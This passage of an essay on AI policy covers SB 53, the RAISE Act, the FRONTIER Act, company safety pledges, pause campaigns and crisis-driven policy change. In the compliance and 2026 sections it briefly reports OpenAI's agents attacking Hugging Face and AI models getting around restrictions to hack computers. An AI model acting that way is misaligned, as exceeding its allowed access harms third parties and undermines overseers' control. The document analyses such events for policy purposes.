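| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | None | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
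| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, as introduced) | Three tiers of developers above 10²⁶ operations, by revenue and spending on AI | Every year for large developers, plus continuous assessment of the very largest | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not passed; one sponsor is rewriting it |

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Her office said the law built on California's framework. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while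 California's allows 15 days.

New York's lawmakers drew on California's work and passed a law with stricter reporting rules, an example of one law leading to a stronger one. But California's law, SB 53, also seems to have had the opposite effect, by giving New York's governor a milder model she could use to weaken a stronger bill.

Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which requires the annual independent audits that California had dropped. The bill had passed by the time Congress saw the federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This is the best example of a ratchet among the state laws, since a second state took up the same kind of statute within a year and added the most expensive requirement missing from the first. Utah tried to follow with a transparency bill, which failed after the White House intervened.

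### What compliance has produced

Under SB 53, as the National Law Review explains, developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. Every three months, the largest developers must also send the office a summary of what they have found about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Both kinds of report are confidential, so they can inform officials but can't alarm voters. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary.

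SB 53 did not require a report on the best-known incident of 2026, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, Mission Local reports. The public instead learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. The attack probably fell below the threshold because of an amendment, conceded while the bill was passing, that limited some reports to incidents causing harm.

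The FRONTIER Act has a wider definition of a critical incident, which includes loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.

SB 53 also makes a company's own safety plan enforceable. The first public test came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to Nolan (2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, who had defended large demands in his exchange with Levin, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company chooses its own plan and may change it, but may not violate it or lie about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

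California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says he was also watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. These are mostly general laws that would apply without SB 53. Bonta also had a binding agreement with OpenAI, made when he cleared the company's restructuring the previous year, that required an internal committee to review each model's safety. California's leverage over OpenAI therefore comes partly, and perhaps mainly, from sources other than its AI statute.

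The whistleblower protections are narrow too. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that they cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may not qualify.

Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic wrote one document for SB 53 and keeps a separate policy. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy and might go beyond legal requirements. This needn't be deceptive, since a company can reasonably separate its legal duties from its voluntary goals. But because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the plan it filed, the attorney general presumably can't enforce the more ambitious promises in the separate policy.

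### Promises by companies

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023. Such a policy lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards each requires, and commits the company to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, was helping to get such policies adopted and also wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

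Karnofsky argued that people who thought the danger small or distant could still agree that certain test results would justify stopping. He expected a commitment to stop under those conditions to attract a much broader coalition than an immediate pause. He also thought good regulation would be very hard to write from scratch, so companies could supply a first attempt for others to improve.

He acknowledged the risk that governments might do nothing more, or only write the company policies into law, but he considered it fairly low. If the public wanted strict rules, he expected politicians to treat the companies' practice as a minimum. If it didn't, he thought industry standards that included a conditional pause would still be a major benefit.

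Governments did use the companies' first attempt at safety policies. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which is close to the outcome Karnofsky had worried about. Illinois then added audits, so not all legislators considered the companies' practice sufficient. Anthropic also didn't use its policy as a reason to oppose legislation.

His hope for agreement on conditional pauses has fared worse. A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 did not prevent this. A pledge that applies only when a company has a significant lead is least useful in a close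 race, when companies are most tempted to skip safeguards.

The pledge lasted less than two and a half years. Nine months after it ended, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would let the government block training when safeguards had not kept up. Karnofsky could say that company policies had made conditional pauses familiar enough for this to be a respectable request. A critic could answer that Amodei needed a law because the voluntary pledge had already failed, and both could be right.

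The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce these commitments. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that campaigners for strict laws should worry about a pact like this, because the number of companies taking part reduced demand for regulation more than the strictness of their promises.

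So far it hasn't had that effect on at least one member of Congress, Trahan, who published a stricter outline of the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Some legislators who wrote binding laws also want voluntary agreements. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot and asked AI companies for an industry-wide pact.

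### Laws that legislators softened

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. The state rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

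The European Union kept its AI Act but postponed the special duties it places on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the first group of these duties will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rest will start in August 2028. The same package banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. So the EU acted fastest on harms that voters can easily picture, the pattern that worried Boyer about the test ban treaty.

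Both laws mainly concern how businesses use AI rather than how companies train frontier models, so they are imperfect precedents for a pause, but they do show that a law can still be contested after it passes. They also affect far more businesses than SB 53 does, which fits the suspicion that small AI laws last because they cost businesses too little to be worth repealing.

### The preemption trade

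The first attempts to stop states from regulating AI offered nothing in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would impose federal safety rules on AI developers in exchange for limits on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Large frontier developers would publish safety plans and give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems twice a year. The federal testing centre would get $300 million over three years. For three years, states could not regulate how companies build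 AI, though they could still regulate how people use it. The new audit and transparency duties would expire along with the broadest limits on the states, unless Congress renewed them.

The draft called for audits twice a year, more than any state required, so in one sense it was the next step up from the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed it as a comprehensive safety bill. The institute argued that the government had been improvising restrictions on AI under legal powers not designed for frontier models.

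Most other reactions were hostile. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. One safety group said the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

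Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes safety groups' rejection of the draft as a bet that they would get a better offer later, because states would keep passing laws and voters would care more about AI. The groups also had allies, such as unions and child-safety campaigners, who would never have traded state powers for rules on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a prominent safety group, ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked preemption and ignored the draft's safety provisions.

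Leicht liked the draft but doesn't think it would have passed anyway. He objects that safety groups ran advertisements against the last politician who considered an unusual compromise on safety, which could deter the next one. That effect is plausible but hard to observe, because nobody can count the bills that cautious legislators decided not to write.

So far, waiting has produced better terms. The FRONTIER Act replaced the draft in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered it an improvement that still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and strong audit provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Trahan credited the draft's critics with making the bill stronger. In November she proposed "floor preemption", under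 which federal law would displace only weaker state laws.

The bill's new text also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, as the critique *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. An employee could still report a danger to the government through the bill's confidential channel, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing her for it.

None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows only that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, which would make her stricter version easier to write, but a Republican president would be less likely to sign it. Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. For anyone who expects dangerous systems soon, each month without federal audits is a drawback of waiting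 for better terms.

Preemption hurts campaigners most if the next strict rule would have come from a state. It might have, since every American frontier safety law so far has come from a state. Fiefia made the related point that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But a state can't negotiate with China or inspect Chinese data centres, so a federal law that helped with those tasks could be worth giving up some state powers.

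Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could provisionally order a model suspended for up to 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk was imminent. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This exclusivity would protect companies from improvised orders, but it could also prevent a president from using an existing power to halt all frontier training after a disaster.

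A second problem is that the responsible official could exempt companies by raising the levels of compute, revenue and spending at which the law applies, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. That leaves tightening the law to Congress, whereas the Montreal Protocol let a majority of its members tighten its limits. Campaigners who support the bill could ask for the official to be able to lower the thresholds too.

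### What so few cases can show

If each new measure were equally likely to be stricter or weaker than the one before, at least five out of six independent measures would be stricter about 11% of the time. The real record is more mixed than five out of six. Its cases also aren't independent, because the same few companies lobbied on most of them, Wiener wrote both California bills, and public concern was rising throughout.

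Choosing different laws could also make the ratchet look stronger or weaker, and there are many to choose from. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

The wording of the laws is better evidence than their number. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appears in both California bills, the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act. SB 53 and both federal proposals also define catastrophe in nearly the same way, as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the closely related laws her preemption clause targeted. Earlier legislators had therefore saved later ones work. They had also given them a flaw to correct, because it was clear from SB 53 by August that a reporting law can miss a widely discussed incident.

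All of this concerns the step from transparency to audits, and none of these laws limits what a company may train. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar propose would set such a limit, but it would create its own department instead of using the Commerce office and licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act. If its sponsors rewrote the ban in 2027 so that an auditor's finding could trigger the halt, pause campaigners would have their first direct example of a small AI law becoming part of a large one.

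## Whether pause campaigns help or harm smaller measures

A bill to halt AI development affects how legislators see an audit bill in the same session. It might make the audit bill look moderate, or it might persuade them that people who worry about AI are unreasonable. Johnston expected the first effect and Levin feared the second, but in 2024 neither had much evidence from AI policy itself. Since then, some members of Congress have proposed stopping data centre construction and banning superintelligence, while others have written milder bills.

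### Radical aims and radical tactics

In a 1984 study of radical flanks in the American civil rights movement, the sociologist Herbert Haines reported that outside donations to moderate black organisations grew as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. Donors may have preferred the moderates once they had seen the radicals. But they had other reasons to give in those years, so the history alone can't show how much the radicals contributed to the increase.

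Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments, published in 2022, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied only the second group's tactics and aims. Support for the moderates rose when the second group used radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

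Radical tactics usually reduce support for the groups that use them. In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues later studied a real protest, surveying about 1,400 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points. The study had no comparison group that missed the protest, so other news may explain part of the change.

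Most of Congress would call PauseAI's aim radical, but the group pursues it by conventional means such as meetings, phone calls and legal protests. The experiments therefore give little support to Johnston's hope that a bold demand makes a smaller one look moderate. They don't support Levin's fear either, but they tested members of the public, who have less reason than a senator to worry about whom they are associated with.

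Some people have used radical tactics against AI companies, and campaigners should not welcome them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two separate groups, but a voter who hears that the suspect posted on PauseAI's server may not see such a clear separation. Legislators might then avoid the whole subject, including the audit bill.

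### The moratorium on data centres

The first prominent test in Congress came in March 2026, when Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to stop construction of AI data centres. The bill also relied on strict chip export controls to keep the industry from building abroad.

A construction ban is a strange way to pause AI, because it would limit future services to customers while still allowing training on existing chips. A mutual pause on training would do nearly the reverse. The supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* explains that under such a pause, people could keep using existing chatbots.

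According to Leicht, moderate Democratic Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole premise of the Sanders bill within hours, and their side's descriptions of it included "idiocy" and "China First". Senator Elissa Slotkin, another moderate Democrat, had her own AI proposal, which Leicht thought had almost nothing in common with the Sanders bill except the term AI. Republican Senator Josh Hawley soon expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, although that falls well short of voting for a moratorium.

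Congress has not passed the moratorium, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it for the new Congress to consider it. Late in the year, the federal government instead enacted the law that speeds up permits for data centres. Sanders has since moved on to the superintelligence ban, which targets what companies develop rather than where they develop it.

The moratorium did no obvious damage to smaller measures. Within about three months, Obernolte and Trahan had released a bipartisan draft with twice-yearly audits, and Illinois legislators had passed a bill with annual audits. If the moratorium had made AI safety disreputable, we would expect moderates to have backed away from such bills. The moratorium may have made their bills look more reasonable, but they might have written them anyway.

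### Why Leicht expects a backlash

Leicht thinks a pause campaign is a mistake even for someone who cares only about catastrophic risk. He first argues that a radical flank can help moderates only if some moderates share its goals and propose a gentler way to reach them. He found no such moderates in March, because the moratorium's support came from the far left and the populist right, and nobody in between was offering a smaller version of a pause.

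Leicht expected this coalition to repel the moderates whose votes it would need. Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, such as on capping credit card interest, without getting much passed. Leicht also expected legislators to condemn the pause because that would be an easy way to show that their own AI proposals were not hostile to technology or growth.

That prediction helps the incremental campaigners. A senator who says "I oppose the moratorium, so I propose audits" is using the radical demand to make her own look moderate, whether or not she shares its aim. Leicht concedes that good policies always need overreaching ones for contrast, but he would prefer a demand that was sounder, less prominent and less closely tied to the political fringes. His argument is stronger as a warning to pause campaigners, who may make audits respectable by discrediting the idea of a pause.

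The second argument concerns what would happen if the campaign succeeded. Leicht expects a pause to pass only with the support of people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and the power of technology companies. Nearly all of these causes have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so when the coalition has to drop something, it will probably drop the safety advocates' priorities, such as limits on the models companies use internally.

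The sponsors would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take far longer than a domestic bill. Leicht thinks they would pass the bill and promise to deal with the treaty later. A single country that refused to join could then attract the chips, money and researchers. He considers this worse than no pause, because frontier development would restart beyond the reach of democratic governments, among people who had learned to avoid their attention.

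Belrose raised the same problem in the 2023 debate, in the discussion under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that supporters can't assume a "stop-gap" pause will lead to a global one just because they call it a stop-gap, and that they have to say whether it would still be worthwhile if no global pause followed.

### The reply to Leicht

A supporter of a global pause replied to Leicht's essay section by section, and Leicht responded to some of the reply. They disagreed first about whether AI development is going well enough to leave alone. Leicht likes the present situation because there is little compute overhang, several private companies lead instead of one government, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He would rather keep these conditions than risk different ones when the industry restarted after a pause.

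The critic answered that a pause is meant to buy time for improvements, and that Leicht was treating it as a random redraw of the whole situation. The critic also argued that overhang matters little compared with the acceleration to expect when AI takes over AI research, that competition between companies drives the race, and that it makes no difference which country leads if the race ends in extinction. Leicht accepted that he had not properly developed the idea of a redraw. He still thought a pause would ruin the investment that funds the current approach, and that determined developers would look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to escape inspection.

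On the politics, the critic thought Leicht assumed that public opinion would stay roughly where it was, when the campaign aims to change it. This looks right in hindsight. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, from October 2026, cites a national poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after hearing about the risk from China.

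Voters still ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. A legislator could reasonably conclude that supporting strong rules is politically safe but will not win many votes.

The critic also doubted that a purely domestic pause would become law, predicting that the national security establishment would oppose it and the president would either veto it or try to negotiate an international one. Leicht found this scenario far too specific. It requires officials who can delay a popular bill but not block it, and a movement that can persuade 60 senators but not the president. Leicht's position seems stronger, because a president under enough pressure to sign a pause would also be under pressure to sign it quickly.

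The critic expected that a pause, if watered down, would become controls built into chips, which would at least be useful for a later treaty. Leicht replied that such controls take a long time to set up and do nothing for voters who are simply angry at technology companies. The chip bills now close to passing fit neither prediction very well. Congress has moved towards chip tracking, as the critic hoped, but mainly to compete with China and with little influence from the pause movement.

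The superintelligence ban is a better test, because it came out of the same political circle as the moratorium. Leicht had expected legislators to take up the fear of job losses and ignore extinction. Yet the ban covers systems that could disempower humanity, and *The AI Preference Cascade* says that Casar, who co-wrote the ban, was convinced of the danger by the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. People worried about extinction have therefore shaped a bill. But the bill would start the American pause without waiting for other countries, which is the order Leicht warned about.

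They also disagreed about whether a domestic pause would be so bad. The critic said that some people who fear extinction would gladly accept the delay from a data-centre moratorium, even one with important parts missing. Grace would presumably agree, since she thinks badly designed rules mostly slow AI down. Carlsmith is more cautious in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant positive difference, but he wants its supporters to stay alert to evidence that a particular version would do more harm than good. A short domestic halt that only used up the American lead might be such a version.

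The last disagreement was about whether safety advocates should join the broader movement against AI. The critic said the movement would exist whatever advocates did, so they should help steer it. Leicht agreed that it would exist but doubted that advocates could steer it precisely enough to get a treaty. He feared they would tie their reputation to it and lose the ability to argue for anything narrower. Events in 2026 favor the critic's view more than Leicht's, since some of the representatives who now take extinction seriously also want audits and reporting rules.

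### Whether companies should stop alone

A campaign can press companies and their employees as well as Congress. In March 2026, protesters outside several AI companies in San Francisco asked each company to promise to stop if every other AI company in the world did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Scott Alexander called this "a reasonable ask", but he thought the companies were so unlikely to make the promise that the protests would mainly raise awareness.

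His essay *Against SURA*, published that autumn, attacks a different demand, which is that companies stop regardless of what their rivals do and that employees resign, even those who work on safety. He wants to protect the best fallback, which he calls Plan C, in case a global pause never comes.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sets out the steps of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

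1. The AI companies that take alignment seriously race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent and truly dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Stopping now would take away the lead that the later steps depend on, and resignations would weaken the third step. Alexander also argues that the two plans need different work. A global pause needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and ways to verify compliance, while Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment.

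The fallback has to be fairly good for this to matter much. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a really well-executed version of Plan C would have a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the plan, was astonished that anyone would rely on solving alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that nobody knows whether a global pause will happen, so it makes sense to care about the fallback, Plan C. He disagrees with Alexander about how a single resignation or protest affects that plan. Plan C would suffer if every careful person left every careful company, but one more resignation might help both the pause and Plan C by alarming the public and the remaining staff. He also denies that safety advocates have reached a consensus in favour of stopping alone. He objects morally to the whole approach because he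 considers "somebody else would build it anyway" a poor excuse for helping to build something that might kill everyone.

Coxon's resignation supports the argument that resignations raise awareness. *The AI Preference Cascade* describes a meeting in Washington soon afterwards that Soares had arranged with one representative, where about six members of Congress stopped by with basic questions, including how much time they had. Anthropic's loss is harder to observe, and a company could probably spare one researcher more easily than fifty.

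Buterin objects that every company can apply the same reasoning to itself, and if five companies each decide they are the careful one, Plan C amounts to a race. He compares Plan C with the openly nationalist view that America should win the AI race and dominate. Plan C is gentler in tone, but under both plans, people who believe they are the good side are supposed to build dangerous AI before the bad side does. He prefers to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander's own essays.

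Let *a* be the chance of a global pause, *S* the chance that things turn out safely if there is one, and *F* the chance that they do under the fallback. Suppose that a company's decision to stop raises *a* by *x* and lowers *F* by *y*. Stopping is then worthwhile if

*x* × (*S* − *F*) > (1 − *a* − *x*) × *y*

If *a* is 10%, *S* is 95% and *F* is 75%, roughly in line with Alexander's overall optimism, a stop that raises the chance of a global pause by 3 percentage points is worthwhile only if it lowers the fallback's chances by less than 0.7 points. Someone who puts *S* at 60% and *F* at 10% could accept a loss of up to 1.7 points. This pessimist also has less to lose, because a plan that will probably fail can't get much worse. So people can disagree about stopping alone even if they agree on how rivals and politicians would react.

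### Stopping for a while

Irving accuses Alexander of arguing against a weak version of a unilateral pause, and says Alexander admits this well into his essay. Irving prefers a conditional pause, in which the company resumes training if nobody follows. This mostly avoids the harm Alexander fears, because the careful researchers stay at the company and it loses only the lead time it spends waiting to see how others react. A company with an eight-month lead that waited two months would still be six months ahead.

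A rival that knows about the condition could wait for the pause to end, though. The pause would work best on companies and governments that want to stop but doubt anyone else would, and least well on those that want to win. A company could make waiting less attractive by keeping the pause's end date vague, but it would then risk more of its own lead. Anthropic has announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model's main training, which is a small experiment of this kind, although Anthropic has not presented it as an invitation to a general pause.

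Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, proposes something similar for a whole country in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It should resume development only if that fails and China seems determined to race whatever happens, and then go as slowly as it can without losing.

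Amodei's plan depends more on domestic rules, which Lifland thinks would not provide enough time. Lifland expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. This shortfall is a reason to want a treaty, but the size of the lead also limits how long the United States could wait for one.

Lifland's version partly answers Leicht and Belrose because, unlike the moratorium, it specifies what happens if the stop-gap fails. A better bill could end the domestic halt on a set date unless China had agreed to a comparable limit, and let Congress extend the halt if talks were going well. China could try to wait out the deadline, as a rival company could wait out Irving's pause. But a president who had stopped American training could more easily convince Beijing that he wanted a deal.

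### When the campaigns help each other

A demand for a pause helps a smaller measure most when the measure's sponsors can reject the pause but still accept the danger behind it. For example, a senator might say that halting AI goes too far but that companies must let outsiders check their systems for the risk of loss of control. If she instead distances herself from pause campaigners by calling loss of control a fantasy, she gives up the best argument for her own audit bill.

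The companies' first safety policies in 2023 benefited from this kind of contrast. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Campaigners who wanted to stop all progress towards advanced AI complained that Amodei used these policies to make a moratorium seem like the most extreme version of an extreme position. The comparison that promoted the smaller measure also discredited the moratorium. Pause campaigners have less reason to mind this when the smaller measure is something a halt would need, such as a chip register, than when it is a company's promise to regulate itself.

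The campaigns can also share an audience. When members of Congress ask what they should do, an incremental campaigner with a finished bill can give them something to act on immediately, while a treaty campaigner has little for them to vote on. The congressional staff who asked PauseAI US about the testing centre's budget were looking for a measure they could act on soon. Pause campaigners lose little by answering such questions, as long as they also say that a testing centre would leave most of the danger in place.

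Pause campaigns and smaller measures are more likely to conflict over the chip bills. Many supporters of those bills want to beat China, so a prominent pause group could lose the Chip Security Act votes by praising it as a step towards halting American AI. This is awkward for anyone who shares Soares' belief in candour. A group can answer questions about its reasons honestly without publicising them, but it would be dishonest to tell members of Congress that it wanted chip tracking only to compete with China.

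Pause campaigns and smaller measures compete for scarce resources. Few people can draft a workable AI bill, committees can consider only so many bills, and funders who pay for a march may have less money for lawyers. If leaders have room for only one AI bill in a session, supporters of the ban and supporters of the FRONTIER Act will compete for that slot. The bill that is ready and has votes will probably get it, which for now favours the FRONTIER Act.

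The conflict is hardest to avoid when one bill would remove something the other depends on. An audit law makes a later halt harder if it blocks stricter state rules or lets only one official suspend a dangerous model, even if its supporters treat pause campaigners well. Better drafting can remove some of these obstacles. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act could accept Trahan's proposal to let states pass stricter rules, and add a power for Congress or the president to impose a general halt under a future treaty. Pause campaigners would then have a practical reason to spend some time helping to pass an audit bill.

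## Whether crises matter more than accumulated steps

Many political scientists doubt that a change as large as a halt to AI development would come from a steady series of smaller ones. They think governments leave most policies nearly alone for years, then change a few of them drastically within months, often after something has gone wrong. If that is true of AI, supporters of smaller measures and supporters of a pause may both overestimate how far they can move opinion in an ordinary year, and underestimate how much depends on what they have ready when a crisis comes.

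### Policy windows and sudden change

In the late 1970s John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three processes that run largely independently of each other. People notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and elections and shifts in the public mood change what politicians want. When the three line up, a large change becomes possible for a while, and Kingdon called this a policy window.

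Some policy windows open on schedule, for example when a budget is due, and others open after a disaster. They tend to close quickly because attention moves elsewhere, sympathetic officials leave, or nobody has a workable proposal. Politicians may also feel that they have dealt with the problem because they have done something about it, so the complacency effect can set in just when a major measure could pass. Specialists seldom have time to invent a proposal once a window is open, so the proposals that pass have usually been around for years.

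Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a similar pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long stable periods interrupted by short bursts of change. In quiet times, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies controls a policy. When outsiders stop believing that circle's account of the policy, new people get involved, and each change draws more attention to the subject. Jones and Baumgartner later looked at yearly changes in American federal spending. They found far more tiny changes, and also more enormous ones, than in the rough bell curve they would expect if budgets moved by many small independent adjustments.

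Crises matter less in this theory than people often assume. In American nuclear power, one of the book's main cases, press coverage had turned negative and the industry's supporters had lost control of regulation well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

American drug law shows how early steps and crises can work together. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933, and in 1938 it passed one that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to keep thalidomide off the American market, while abroad it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. When Americans learned about this in 1962, Congress already had a drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver that had grown out of hearings on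 high prices, and it passed a version within months. The new law's best-known provision requires companies to prove that drugs work, although the scandal was about safety.

So the earlier law limited the damage, and when the crisis came, legislators passed whatever bill was available, even though it had been written in response to a different complaint. For AI, this suggests that a small measure's effect on public opinion may matter less than what it leaves in place, such as a draft bill with known flaws, an office that can act the week a crisis begins, or a tested way to find chips.

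### What the summer of 2026 changed

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September come closest to testing whether crises matter more than accumulated steps. Wiblin thinks the two events did more than anything else to build support in Congress for acting on AI.

The polls can't confirm much of this. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, cites an October poll in which most voters thought Congress and the Trump administration weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. The article gives no figure from before July. Strong support for regulation also goes back to 2023, so the incidents didn't create it. They may have made people care more, but to show that, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after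 an event.

The change in bills is easier to trace. Representative Subramanyam's containment language for the FRONTIER Act and Trahan's proposed duties on recursive self-improvement both came after the attack. When Sanders and Casar introduced their superintelligence ban on 23 September, one reason they gave was that AI models had recently got around restrictions to hack into computers, according to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. But the proposals for audits and incident reporting date from June, before the attack, and Sanders' data-centre moratorium dates from March. The summer's events mostly made existing proposals stricter, roughly as Kingdon would have predicted.

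None of these bills has passed. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described American AI legislation as largely stalled.

Companies changed their behavior, but only temporarily or partly. According to Rodriguez (2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, and used the time to improve security and run more tests. It then released the model although its testers couldn't vouch for it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's second essay, says Anthropic's postponed training is now due to start in January, and the company will delay it further if its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others,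 while smaller-scale research continues.

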